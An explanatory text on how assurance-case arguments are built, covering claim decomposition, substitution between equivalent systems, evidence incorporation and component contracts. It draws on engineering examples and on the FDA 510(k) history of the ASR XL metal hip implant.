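One way to define "acceptably safe" is to let whoever is formally responsible decide. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, who wrote their templates with British defence projects in mind, define it as meeting the safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign them off. They note that in other industries the test might be acceptance by a regulator. This makes clear who decides, but officials can approve a dangerous system, so their approval alone doesn't show that the definition was adequate.

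HSE's limits have a broader basis. HSE first published its account of tolerable nuclear risks in 1988, after a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield. It believed the public should know how large these risks were and how the industry controlled them. It received more than 150 responses before it published the 2001 document, which extended the approach beyond nuclear power. The limits are still a policy, not a discovery about what "tolerable" means, but an author who adopts them can at least say that the people who chose the numbers were not the ones seeking approval. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which applies the same approach to nuclear sites, also considers wider factors and acknowledges limits to its decision-making.

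New technologies may have no such policy to borrow. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* finds no consensus yet on what "safe", "ethical" or "fair" should mean for AI. The requirements also depend on the vehicle, since a slow one in a restricted area needs different performance from one on a motorway. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues add that society may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one. If so, a limit that people accept for human drivers might be too lax for a self-driving car.

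### Can the step be deductive?

Whether the precise claim and the side-claim can together imply the vague one depends on where the vague word gets its meaning.

The author can stipulate a meaning. Rushby discusses a proposal by Graydon that the context notes in a GSN diagram should contain "explications", which are definitions that readers substitute for a term wherever it appears. If "safe" is only an abbreviation for the final claim in the table, the step from one to the other cannot fail. But the top claim then means no more than the precise claim, and it will mislead anyone who reads "safe" in its ordinary sense.

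An author can deduce the vague claim from the precise one even if a word such as "safe" keeps its ordinary meaning. Nobody can name the exact failure rate at which a system stops being safe, but nobody can name the exact height at which a man becomes tall either, and a man of 2.1 metres is certainly tall. The side-claim requires only that the precise claim be enough to establish the vague one, so the author can avoid the borderline by choosing a limit so strict that no reasonable person would dispute it. Engineers may still be unable to build a system that meets such a limit, or to show that it does.

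Completeness is the harder problem, because "safe" ordinarily covers every serious harm, including harms that nobody has thought of, and even a strict limit on one kind of failure does not exclude the others. A side-claim that the case has covered every serious harm would make the step deductive, but somebody would still have to judge whether that is true, just as somebody has to judge whether a list of hazards is complete. An author is unlikely to have a well-accepted theory of what "safe" means, of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby hope for, and more likely to have a regulator's policy, a record of past accidents and the views of the people at risk.

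## Decomposition: dividing a claim into parts

Decomposition divides a claim into subclaims that different people can support separately. Even a precise claim often covers too much for a single test or analysis to support. For example, an author may replace "the shutdown system is safe" with a limit on how often the fuel valve stays open, but the argument must still cover the temperature sensor, the software and the valve.

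Bloomfield and Rushby describe decomposition as dividing a claim "over some explicit enumeration", such as a list of components, periods or hazards. The list has to be explicit so that a reviewer can ask what is missing from it.

### What an author can divide

Rushby considers general decomposition too broad to be a building block, because whether a step is sound depends on the property, the system and how the parts fit together. Adelard therefore distinguishes several narrower forms. The table gives an example of each form, many of them Rushby's, and something an author might leave out.

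| What the author divides | Example | What the author might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Components | A program raises no runtime exceptions because none of its components does. | The code that connects the components |
| Architecture | The design stops faults from spreading, and each component works when no faults reach it from outside. | A shared power supply through which faults can spread |
| Property | A system is secure because it protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data. | The ability to prove who changed a record |
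| Environment | An aircraft system works on the ground, in the air and in the transition between them. | An emergency landing on water |
| Function | A shutdown system measures the temperature, recognises overheating and closes the valve. | Restarting the plant afterwards |
| Mode | A control system works during takeoff, climb, cruise and landing. | An abandoned landing |
| Configuration | A system works with two sensors and with three. | Running on one sensor while engineers repair the other |
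| Time | A property holds when the system starts and remains true afterwards. | A software update during operation |

An author who decomposes a claim by architecture relies on the design as well as the parts. In Rushby's example, a partitioning architecture keeps a fault in one component from disturbing the others. Once the author has established this, they can assume in each of the other subclaims that the component is largely protected from faults elsewhere. Otherwise they would have to show that every component can cope with anything a faulty component might do.

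Decomposition over time can cover an unlimited period with only two subclaims. If a property holds at the start, and no action of the system can change it from true to false, then it always holds. Mathematicians call this reasoning induction, but it counts as deductive in an assurance case. Rushby suggests a coarser division for a nuclear reactor, into the safety of its operation and the safety of its disposal plan.

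The forms of decomposition overlap. Rushby lists the ground, the air and the transition between them as environments, but elsewhere he calls them modes. The label makes little difference, because whoever writes the case still has to show that there is no fourth environment or mode.

Rushby was surprised that Adelard's list did not include hazards, since dividing a safety claim by hazard is one of the most common ways to organise a case. He guessed that Adelard might treat this as decomposition by environment, because its guidance mentions different kinds of environmental threat. That would cover hazards such as floods and attackers, but it fits poorly when a valve sticks because its own parts have rusted. Bloomfield and Rushby now include hazards among their standard examples of decomposition.

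### The two parts of the side-claim

Suppose a manufacturer claims that a circuit board contains no lead because none of its 40 parts does. This argument also assumes that the 40 parts are everything on the board, and that a board contains no lead if nothing on it does. The second assumption is obviously true, but the first is false if the manufacturer forgot the solder, which joins the parts together and often contains lead.

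Suppose someone argues that the board costs less than £10 because each part does. The argument fails even if the list of parts is complete, solder included, because 40 parts at £1 each cost £40.

The side-claim of a decomposition therefore has two parts: the list is complete, and the subclaims about the items on the list together entail the parent claim. In the simplest case, the author claims the same property C for the whole system X and for each of its parts, X₁ to Xₙ:

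C(X₁) ∧ C(X₂) ∧ … ∧ C(Xₙ) → C(X)

Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes over its elements", meaning that the whole has the property whenever every element has it. For example, a board contains no lead if none of its parts contains lead, but it can cost more than £10 even if each part costs less than that.

In the general case, the author needs a different subclaim for each part:

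C₁(X₁) ∧ C₂(X₂) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(Xₙ) → C(X)

The manufacturer could use this form to repair the cost argument by giving each part its own price limit and choosing limits that add up to less than £10.

When the author divides the property instead of the system, the two parts of the side-claim are almost the same. For example, if security consists only of confidentiality, integrity and availability, then a system with all three is secure, so the only difficulty is deciding whether the list is complete.

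A published case for a stepwise shutdown system, part of which Rushby reproduces, shows how an author can include the connections between parts in a decomposition. One of its claims is that the software's test environment was adequate. The side-claim lists the parts of that environment: a model of the software's surroundings, the testing tools, and "their integration". The author gives the integration its own subclaim, which makes a reviewer less likely to overlook it. Lower down, the author divides the testing tools in the same way, into the harness that runs the tests, the oracle that judges the results, and the interaction between the two.

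The subclaims of a decomposition normally combine with "and", but not every notation makes this clear. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that people still rely on expert judgement to decide whether an author intends the subclaims to hold jointly. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow decompositions that combine subclaims with "or", which are useful for refuting a claim. For example, a critic can refute the claim that an aircraft system works throughout a flight by showing that it fails either on the ground or in the air.

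### Properties that pass from parts to the whole

The absence of runtime exceptions is a good candidate for the simple form. An exception occurs at a particular instruction, and every instruction belongs to a component or to the code that connects components. If no instruction raises an exception, neither does the program.

One component can cause an exception in another without passing it bad data. Suppose a computer has 1,000 megabytes of memory, and two components need 600 and 700 megabytes. Each runs without trouble on its own, but when they run together, one of them tries to allocate more memory than is available and raises an exception. The subclaim must therefore be that a component raises no exceptions while the others are running. Engineers cannot establish this by testing the component alone.

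A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Rushby points out that nobody can show that an aircraft is safe by arguing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. A mechanic might connect a working rudder the wrong way round, so that the aircraft turns left when the pilot steers right. The wings might be strong enough for the aircraft they were designed for but too weak for this one. An author can instead set a specific requirement for each part, such as the load that the wings must bear, but then has to show that meeting all these requirements makes the aircraft safe.

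Rushby's example of the general form is a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds. Its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, for a total of 9, so the connections between them can add at most 1. If there are two connections and each takes 0.6 milliseconds, the response can take 10.2 milliseconds even though every subsystem meets its own limit. The side-claim also has to rule out repetition. If the first subsystem sometimes needs to take a second reading, the subsystems alone can take 12 milliseconds.

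An author could equally treat this step as a calculation, because the total is the sum of the parts. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the decomposition and calculation blocks very similar.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses an AI safety case that uses the same arithmetic. The parent claim is that the developer takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The subclaims are that monitoring detects a novel cyberattack within one day, that staff update the safety case within five days of detecting it, and that they take the system offline within one day of the case's top claim becoming false. These limits add up to exactly seven days, which is enough if each period begins when the previous one ends. The weak point is the start of the last period. If staff finish the update and then spend a day debating whether the top claim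 is still true, removal could take eight days.

### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Sometimes every part has a property but the whole does not, because of how the parts interact. Suppose a plant's computer runs two programs. The first closes the fuel valve and records the time in a log. It reserves the valve, then the log, and releases both when it is done. The second writes reports on the valve's position. It reserves the log first, then the valve. Only one program can reserve each item at a time.

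Each program always finishes when it runs alone. But if both start at the same moment, the first may reserve the valve while the second reserves the log. Each then waits for the other to release what it needs, so neither finishes. Programmers call this a deadlock. Engineers can't find it by testing each program alone, no matter how many tests they run.

An argument that the system never gets stuck because neither program gets stuck would cover every program but reach a false conclusion. The programmers can fix both the system and the argument by making every program reserve the log before the valve. A program that holds the valve then already has the log, so it can finish its work and release both. The new subclaim for each program is that it follows this order and always finishes once it has what it needs. Engineers can check this one program at a time, and together the subclaims entail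 that these two programs never deadlock over the log and the valve.

The repair illustrates a common pattern. When a property doesn't distribute over the parts, the author may be able to find a stronger or different property of each part that is enough to establish the original property for the whole. Finding it usually takes knowledge of the subject (here, how deadlocks arise), and sometimes, as here, the engineers also have to change the system.

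### Hazards and their combinations

Suppose the chemical plant has two hazards, and engineers have designed a response to each. If the vessel overheats, an electric pump circulates cold water around it. If flammable gas leaks, a safety system cuts off the electricity so that a spark cannot ignite the gas.

An author might divide the claim that the plant is safe into two subclaims, one for overheating and one for gas leaks. Both subclaims could be true and the plant could still be unsafe. If the vessel overheats during a gas leak, the response to the leak switches off the pump that the response to overheating needs.

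Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a decomposition over two hazards needs at least three subclaims, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. They add that the case may also have to cover a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with the first occurrence. In the plant, the vessel might overheat again before the cold water tank has refilled.

With n hazards, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one is present, so ten hazards give 1,023 combinations. Even if the author considers only single hazards and pairs, there are 55. Writing a separate argument for each combination is impractical, so authors need ways to deal with many at once. They might show that two hazards cannot occur together, or that the responses to them share no equipment and do not interfere with each other.

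They might also argue that a combination is too rare to matter. If overheating and gas leaks each affect the plant on one day in 1,000 and occur independently, both affect it on only one day in a million. But a fire could both heat the vessel and damage a gas pipe. If fires cause a tenth of the leaks and always overheat the vessel, both hazards are present on at least one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

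Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the third subclaim could cover "everything else". The list is then complete by definition and needs no evidence of completeness, since every situation involves the first hazard alone, the second alone, or something else. But the case is no easier to complete, because the author now has to show that the plant is safe in every remaining situation, including those that nobody has imagined.

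### Showing that the list is complete

Some lists are complete as a matter of logic. Rushby discusses the claim that an aircraft software's high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements for the system it belongs to. He divides this into two subclaims: everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and the software requirements contain nothing that the system does not need. Together, these cover every possible mismatch. Other lists are complete because of the system's design. If a program records its current mode in a variable that can take only four values, an engineer can read the list of modes from the code.

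Hazards are different because people have to search for them. Rushby takes a typical example from the Goal Structuring Notation standard, which divides the safety of a control system among three hazards. Engineers have eliminated the first, the second must occur less than once in a million years, and the third less than once in a thousand years. "All hazards have been identified" appears as an assumption, with no supporting evidence. The example also has no goal for two hazards occurring together. It is meant to teach the notation, but an author who copied its structure would leave out the hardest part of the case.

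Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence that the team diligently used an accepted method to search for hazards. They judge the method by its past record and the reasons for expecting it to work. The number of hazards found is a poor measure, because a long list may still omit the one that matters.

Two teams could also search separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, with 12 in common, so together they know of 23. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 25 in total, including two that neither team found. This estimate is useful mainly as a warning, because it assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. If both teams had found the same 20 hazards, the estimate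 would be 20 in total, even if both had missed a kind of hazard that neither knew how to look for.

Authors can also take their list of subclaims from a theory that specialists have developed. Many people can review such a theory and use it in different cases, so somebody is more likely to notice an omission. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a proper theory of testing would probably add several subclaims to the three in their argument about a test process.

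A gap may also come from how an author has defined the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expands part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and says that a reviewer could, for example, add the defeater that this part considers only monetary harms. An attack that shut down a hospital might kill patients while costing relatively little, and searching harder for ways to steal money would not reveal it. The author would have to return to the concretion step and widen the definition of harm.

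### Different subclaims with a common cause

Two subclaims can be distinct in meaning and still be true or false for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a computer that runs several tasks and must keep them from interfering with one another. An author can divide the claim that the tasks don't interfere into time partitioning, which means that no task can take processor time reserved for another, and space partitioning, which means that no task can reach another's memory. A system could have either without the other, but if the kernel, the operating system's central program, enforces both, a single bug in it could break both.

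This common cause doesn't make the decomposition unsound, because the tasks are still separate if both subclaims are true and tasks can interfere only through time and memory. But it does affect how far people should trust the subclaims. A reviewer who finds a fault in the kernel has to reconsider both, and anyone who combines the doubts about them numerically can't assume independence. If the author has also used partitioning to argue that each component can ignore faults in its neighbours, a kernel fault undermines the argument for every component.

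Dependence between subclaims is more dangerous when they are supposed to back each other up. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in normal operation. Such code is a hazard because a fault might cause it to run. In their example, testing has not covered quite enough of the program, so the author adds static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby class this as a decomposition, although the testing and the analysis both address the whole program rather than separate parts of it. They join the subclaims with "and" because each method removes some doubts that the other leaves.

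The second method adds much only if it can catch what the first one misses. If the engineers gave the testers and the analysis tool the same incomplete list of source files, both would miss unreachable code in an omitted file. The side-claim therefore has to establish that the two methods are diverse enough, and a reviewer should look for anything they share.

### Contracts between components

An author who divides a large system into components has to show that the components work together, preferably without reconsidering the whole system whenever one of them changes. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) offer a method for this in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that provides assurance for ships and other industrial systems, and they take the idea of a contract from computer science.

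A component's contract consists of a set of assumptions and a guarantee. The component must provide the guarantee whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumptions. Those surroundings include the other components and the outside world.

Suppose a sensor sends temperature readings to a controller. The controller's contract guarantees a decision within 4 milliseconds of each reading, on the assumption that the controller receives at most 200 readings a second. The sensor's contract guarantees at most 100 readings a second. The author needs three arguments: that the sensor meets its guarantee, that the controller meets its guarantee if the assumption holds, and that the sensor's guarantee is strong enough to satisfy the controller's assumption. The third is easy because 100 readings a second is within the controller's limit of 200.

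If the company later installs a faster sensor that sends 500 readings a second, both components may still meet their contracts, but the third argument fails, and a reviewer can see where the problem is. Without the contracts, the company might have assumed that the system was still fast enough.

McGeorge and Glomsrud give each of these arguments its own module in the assurance case. Their example system has three components and four links, so the case has eight modules, one for the system, one for each component and one for each link. The system's module refers only to what the system assumes about its components, so engineers can replace a component without rewriting that module, as long as they can still justify the link. Specialists can also write the argument for their component without learning the theory of contracts.

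In *Assurance Cases for Block-configurable Software*, Hawkins, Miyazawa and colleagues take a similar approach to software that engineers adapt by rearranging existing components. They use formal analysis to find a component's preconditions and build a modular assurance case on the results. They aim to reuse as much of the argument and repeat as little of the checking as possible after a change.

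Contracts help most with the second part of the side-claim. The author checks each link, and the theory of contracts justifies the step from the components and links to the system's guarantee, so the author doesn't have to assert that good components make a good system. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain how to show that a component meets its contract. They also require competent experts to have checked the overall structure of contracts, and they rely on a separate method to show that the contracts cover every interaction, including behaviour that emerges only when the components work together. For example, if no contract covers heat, the controller may meet its time limit until engineers mount it next to a hot motor.

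Authors also have to avoid circular assumptions. The first of the two deadlocked programs could have guaranteed to release the valve if the second released the log, while the second guaranteed to release the log if the first released the valve. Both could then wait forever without breaking their contracts. Rushby notes more generally that an argument can become circular if its author may interpret each subclaim assuming all the others are true. He suggests that each subclaim should rely only on those that come before it. Under that rule, one of the two programs would have to guarantee a release without waiting for the other.

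## Substitution: arguing from one thing to an equivalent one

Substitution is the step from what engineers know about one system to a claim about an equivalent one. They use it because they often cannot test the thing a claim describes, even after dividing the claim into smaller ones. For example, they would not overheat a full vessel in a chemical plant a thousand times to see whether the fuel valve closes. Instead, they test a simulated vessel or rely on the record of an earlier version of the shutdown system, and argue from that to a claim about the system they want to use.

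Bloomfield and Rushby give the step a general form, in which property A of an object P establishes property B of an object Q. If W is the side-claim, the step is:

W → (A(P) → B(Q))

They call P and Q models, meaning descriptions of the system from some point of view, such as its timing, and at some level of detail. A case needs many substitutions because the properties engineers can observe are usually very different from the ones they care about. For example, they can measure how many objects a car's vision system identifies correctly, but the top claim is that the car is safe.

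In most substitutions, either the property or the object stays the same.

| What changes | Subclaim | Parent claim | What the side-claim must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The simulated fuel valve is never open when the vessel is too hot. | The real valve is never open when the vessel is too hot. | Anything the real valve can do, the simulated valve can do too. |
| Object | Version 3.2 closes the valve in time. | Version 3.3 closes the valve in time. | No difference between the versions delays the valve. |
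| Object | The program meets its detailed requirements. | The program meets its general requirements. | The detailed requirements cover everything in the general ones. |
| Property | Tests written from the requirements exercised all of the program. | The program contains no unreachable code. | The theory linking tests to unreachable code is right and applies to these tests. |
| Property | The developers followed the strictest level of a software standard. | The software fails at most once in a billion hours. | Following the standard is enough to achieve that rate. |

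### Same property, different object

When only the object changes, the side-claim is that the two objects are equivalent. Engineers can support it informally by traceability analysis, matching each item in one description to an item in the other. They can also support it formally by proving that there is a homomorphism, a mapping from one description to the other that preserves its structure. For instance, if the descriptions are a program and a model of it, every step the program can take has to correspond to a step in the model.

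That mapping runs in one direction, which is enough for many claims. Suppose the real fuel valve has a lock that holds it shut after a shutdown, and the engineers leave the lock out of their model. The simulated valve can then do everything the real one can, and it can also reopen when the lock would keep the real one shut. So if the simulated valve is never open when the vessel is too hot, the real valve never is either.

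The same model can't show that operators can restart the plant, because they can always reopen the simulated valve, but the real lock might jam. And if the model runs on a fast desktop computer, its response times can't be used to predict the plant's. The model and the plant are equivalent for the claim about overheating, but not for the claims about restarting and speed.

Rushby therefore asks only that a model and a system be adequately equivalent for the purpose. *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability* (Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about replacing a real power network with a simulation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) loosens the definition further by referring to a "similar" object. A reviewer cannot tell from "equivalent" or "similar" what to check. "Any failure of the valve to close in the plant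 could also occur in the model" is a better side-claim than "the model is equivalent to the plant" because an engineer can try to refute it.

Rushby also suggests using substitution when a company upgrades a system or changes how the system is made. The author then has to list the differences between the old and new versions and show that none of them affects the property. Even a change that seems unrelated to the property can affect it. For example, version 3.3 of the shutdown system might only add a graph to the operators' screen, but if the screen and the valve share a processor, drawing the graph could delay the signal to the valve, which has to close in time. The list can also be incomplete, for example if the programmers forgot to mention that they had switched to a new compiler, the tool that translates their code into machine instructions.

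### Same object, different property

When only the property changes, the author has to show that anything of this kind with property A also has property B, rather than show equivalence. The author usually cites a theory to do so. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says that authors often use this form to turn something measured into something useful.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Engineers write tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the program the tests exercise. For critical aircraft software, they use a demanding measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Tests written from the requirements should not exercise code that serves no requirement, and the tool will report that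 code as a gap. If the tool reports no gaps, the program should therefore contain no such code.

This reasoning depends on where the tests came from. Suppose the tool reports a gap, and a tester reads the program and writes a test just to run the missing lines. The tool now reports full coverage, but the program still contains code that serves no requirement. The author can truthfully cite the same measurement as before, but it no longer rules out such code.

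An author can also argue from compliance with a standard to a rate of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that aviation regulations treat Level A of DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, as suitable where the probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion, usually per hour of flight. Level D is enough for one in a thousand. Testing alone could not confirm the stricter figure, because it would take about a billion hours without a failure, which they estimate at around 115,000 years. The best support for this step from compliance to a failure rate is the safety record of already certified aircraft. Rushby thinks it is unclear how far this record applies to new kinds of systems and new methods of assurance.

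### Keeping the theory outside the argument

In Holloway's example, Jon's father wants to know whether Tim is a safe driver. Holloway put the support for each of his four conditions inside the argument, though he was illustrating how assurance cases work, not recommending this arrangement. Bloomfield and Rushby think the father would also want a long discussion of how safely young men drive, with historical data, statistics and risk factors. Including all of it would overwhelm the argument and require the author to be an expert on the subject, even though their next case might concern radiation therapy or the explosive bolts on a spacecraft.

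They rework the example as a substitution that cites a theory of young men's driving, which specialists develop outside the case. The observable features that the theory requires of a safe driver may turn out to be Holloway's four conditions, but the argument itself now needs little more than this:

- **Subclaim:** Tim has the features that the theory identifies.
- **Side-claim:** The theory is credible and applies to Tim.
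- **Parent claim:** Tim is a safe driver.

To support the side-claim, the author can say who wrote and reviewed the theory, whether practitioners accept it and where people have used it before. The safety of Tim's car and the hazards of the route would need their own theories or evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby class this substitution as a change of property, from the observable features to safe driving. But the object also changes, because the theory is about young men in general and the parent claim is about one of them. The second half of the side-claim has to cover that change.

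The choice of block is partly a matter of taste. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that an author could instead treat the four conditions as hazards that young male drivers pose. A hazard analysis would then supply them as evidence. With either block, the specialist work stays outside the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect shared theories to reduce duplicated work and replace "homespun" treatments of standard topics. A reviewer can also get an overview of a case from the list of theories it uses. Some theories come with a template, a ready-made piece of argument with blanks for the name of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby's software can search a library of these templates and assemble parts of a case automatically. They compare their templates to subroutines, which programmers call without rereading the code inside. In other tools, the author copies a template's diagram into the case and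 has to justify it again.

The disadvantage is that readers of the case no longer see the theory's assumptions. Suppose the specialists studied young men driving alone. Tim will have Jon in the car, and perhaps other friends, who may distract him. A father reading a long argument about young drivers might think of this, but he is less likely to when the argument cites an accepted theory instead.

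To address this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the theory's developers attach side-claims to the template, which every author who uses it must support. The developers can turn some side-claims into preconditions that authors must satisfy before using the template. For example, a theory about requirements written in CLEAR, a notation from Honeywell, applies only to requirements in that notation. Side-claims cover only the assumptions that the developers noticed. If every driver they studied was alone, they may never have thought to mention passengers. Such an error affects every case that cites the theory, whereas an error in an argument written for one system affects only that system.

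### Substantial equivalence in medicine

Rushby's first example of substitution is the "510(k)" procedure, by which many medical devices reach the American market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. Biomet's *510(k) Summary* (2004), for instance, compares a new artificial hip with the company's earlier hips. The procedure lets manufacturers make modest improvements without repeating years of clinical research.

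Set out as a substitution, the reasoning that a patient might expect is:

- **Subclaim:** The predicate is safe and effective.
- **Side-claim:** The new device is equivalent to the predicate in every way that affects safety and effectiveness.
- **Parent claim:** The new device is safe and effective.

FDA reviews the side-claim. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) point out in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that nobody may ever have established the subclaim, because the predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. The chain can go back to devices on sale before 1976, when Congress introduced the system. A predicate may be a device that its maker has recalled, as long as FDA did not formally remove it from the market and no court found against it. Clearance therefore means only that FDA considers the new device no less safe and effective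 than its predicate.

Congress intended the riskiest devices to go through premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical data. It temporarily let some older types use the 510(k) route instead, and in 1990 it told FDA to set a schedule for ending this exception. In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use the 510(k) route, including artificial hips in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup.

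One of these was DePuy's ASR XL, which FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, Australia's register of joint replacements reported in September 2008 that an unusually large number of patients with the device needed another operation, and in 2010 the register for England and Wales put the share needing one within five years at about 13%, more than four times the figure for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 patients had received an ASR hip since 2003, counting both the total replacement and a version that resurfaces the joint. In some patients the implant came loose or damaged the surrounding tissue.

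Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA's database and freedom of information requests to trace the ancestry of the ASR XL back more than five decades, through 95 devices, including 52 different cup components and 15 different heads and sleeves. The ancestry began with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients with these hips were much more likely to need another operation than patients with other hips.

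### Three faults in the chain

The chain's most basic fault is that it had no sound starting point. Even a perfect copy of the McKee-Farrar hip would have had the same problems. Substitution carries a property from one object to another, so someone has to establish separately that the first object has it.

The comparison itself was also faulty. DePuy claimed that the ASR XL resembled earlier hips in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its head. Each feature had a precedent, but no earlier hip had combined all three, so these resemblances did not make the ASR XL equivalent to any of them. Ardaugh and colleagues call this kind of comparison a "split predicate". In CAE terms, DePuy decomposed its claim by feature without showing that safe features make a safe hip.

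The remaining fault is that small differences in safety can add up over a chain of comparisons, even if the first device is safe and each later device is compared with a single predicate. Exact equivalence is transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. "No less safe than" is also transitive. But reviewers can rarely establish either relation exactly, so they accept small differences, and "nearly as safe as" is not transitive. If each new device may be riskier than its predicate by up to a small amount d, the nth new device may be riskier than the original by up to n × d, even though every comparison met the rule.

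Metal hip implants show how this could happen. A study in *The Lancet*, reported by RAPS, found that the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips was 2% higher for each extra millimetre of head size. Suppose a company makes the head 2 millimetres larger in every new model. One enlargement would raise the failure rate by about 4%, which a reviewer might reasonably ignore. If the increases compound, ten enlargements would raise it by about 49%.

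Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, call this gradual drift "predicate creep". They traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot to 50 devices under 15 FDA product codes, including those for surgical gauze and operating tables. They propose using a change of code as a warning that the technology may have changed abruptly. This would be quicker than comparing every pair of devices, but it could miss a hip implant whose head gets slightly larger with each new device while the code stays the same.

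Outsiders may be unable to follow the chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* started from the 77 meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and examined 771 links among 477 meshes, but it could not trace some meshes further back because their public records did not identify the predicate. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite another study of surgical robots, in which only 7.3% of clearances included clinical data and 27.9% included no supporting data.

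The history of the ASR XL does not show how much of the harm came from drift, because the hips at the start of the chain were already poor. Nor does it show that the 510(k) route is generally unsafe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that most academics think comparison with a single predicate gives significant assurance in most cases, and they think laboratory testing usually controls the risk from small changes. Premarket approval, the stricter process, also has gaps. Redberg told UCSF (2013) that it does not always involve randomised trials. There is a narrower but strong case against the ASR XL's clearance, because it never depended on anyone having shown that a hip of this kind was safe.

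A longer chain can be more convincing than a shorter one. For its three most critical levels, DO-178C requires developers to write detailed requirements between the general requirements and the program, but Level D lets them skip this step. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that people have more confidence in two smaller steps than in one large leap. Each step in the software chain is supposed to preserve the requirements completely, so there is no permitted error to accumulate. When an author can show only near-equivalence, it is safer to compare each new version with the last one that people studied directly, and to collect new evidence once the total difference becomes too large.

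### When an equivalence lapses

A substitution that is sound when the author makes it can also become unsound later. Suppose a company installs its shutdown system at a second plant because the system has worked well for years at the first. The system starts closing the fuel valve when the vessel reaches 500 degrees, and the valve takes 5 seconds to close. The vessel at each plant heats up by 2 degrees a second and bursts at 520 degrees. The temperature therefore peaks at 510 degrees at both plants, and the argument from the first plant to the second is reasonable.

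The second plant then switches to a fuel that heats the vessel by 6 degrees a second. The temperature reaches 530 before the valve closes, and the vessel bursts, although the shutdown system has not changed. The vessel can also burst if the surroundings stay the same but the system ages. With the original fuel, a worn valve that takes 12 seconds to close lets the temperature reach 524.

Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. The temperature peaks at 515 degrees if the fuel heats the vessel by 3 degrees a second, and at 514 if the valve takes 7 seconds, but it reaches 521 if both happen. An engineer who only compares each change separately with the original plant will miss this combined effect.

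FDA similarly limits its findings. In its clearance letter for *Smith & Nephew Hip Systems*, FDA found the devices substantially equivalent only "for the indications for use stated", meaning the medical purposes listed with the letter. A surgeon who implants one for another purpose cannot rely on the comparison.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) notes that keeping a case up to date becomes especially complex when requirements change or a component degrades, which it describes as common in systems that learn. The wording of a side-claim largely determines how easily people notice when it stops being true. If it states only that the two plants are equivalent, nobody at the second plant has a reason to reread it when the fuel changes, but if it states that the heating rate multiplied by the closing time must stay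 below 20 degrees, the operators can check it from measurements they already take.

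## Evidence incorporation: from observations to a first claim

Four of the five blocks lead from one or more claims to another claim. Evidence incorporation comes at the bottom of a case and leads from something people have observed, such as a series of tests or a design review, to a claim.

Logic alone cannot settle whether such a step is sound. A reviewer can ask whether "the sensor works" and "the valve works" together imply "the shutdown system works", because all three are statements. A folder of test results is not a statement and cannot imply anything, so somebody has to read it and judge how strongly it supports the claim. For this judgement, Bloomfield and Rushby use epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies when a belief is justified, and express the strength of a belief as a probability.

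They also distinguish evidence from data. Results become evidence only when an author uses them to support a claim, and the evidence is usually a whole test campaign, not a single test. Even an item that sounds like one judgement often summarises many. For example, DO-178C calls for developers of aircraft software to establish "software load control", which means suitable safeguards whenever anyone loads program or data files into the aircraft's system. Somebody has to check them for each file.

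Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to do this collecting and checking outside the argument, where they also keep theories. If engineers rerun ten of 5,000 tests, they update the summary, and the argument refers to the new version.

### First what the evidence is, then what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using evidence in two steps. An evidence incorporation block supports a measured claim, which states what the evidence is. A substitution block then leads from the measured claim to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system.

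| Evidence | Measured claim | Useful claim |
|---|---|---|
| A test campaign based on the requirements | The tests reached the specified coverage. | The program contains no unreachable code. |
| A series of random tests | The program did not fail in any of the tests. | The program is at least 99% reliable. |
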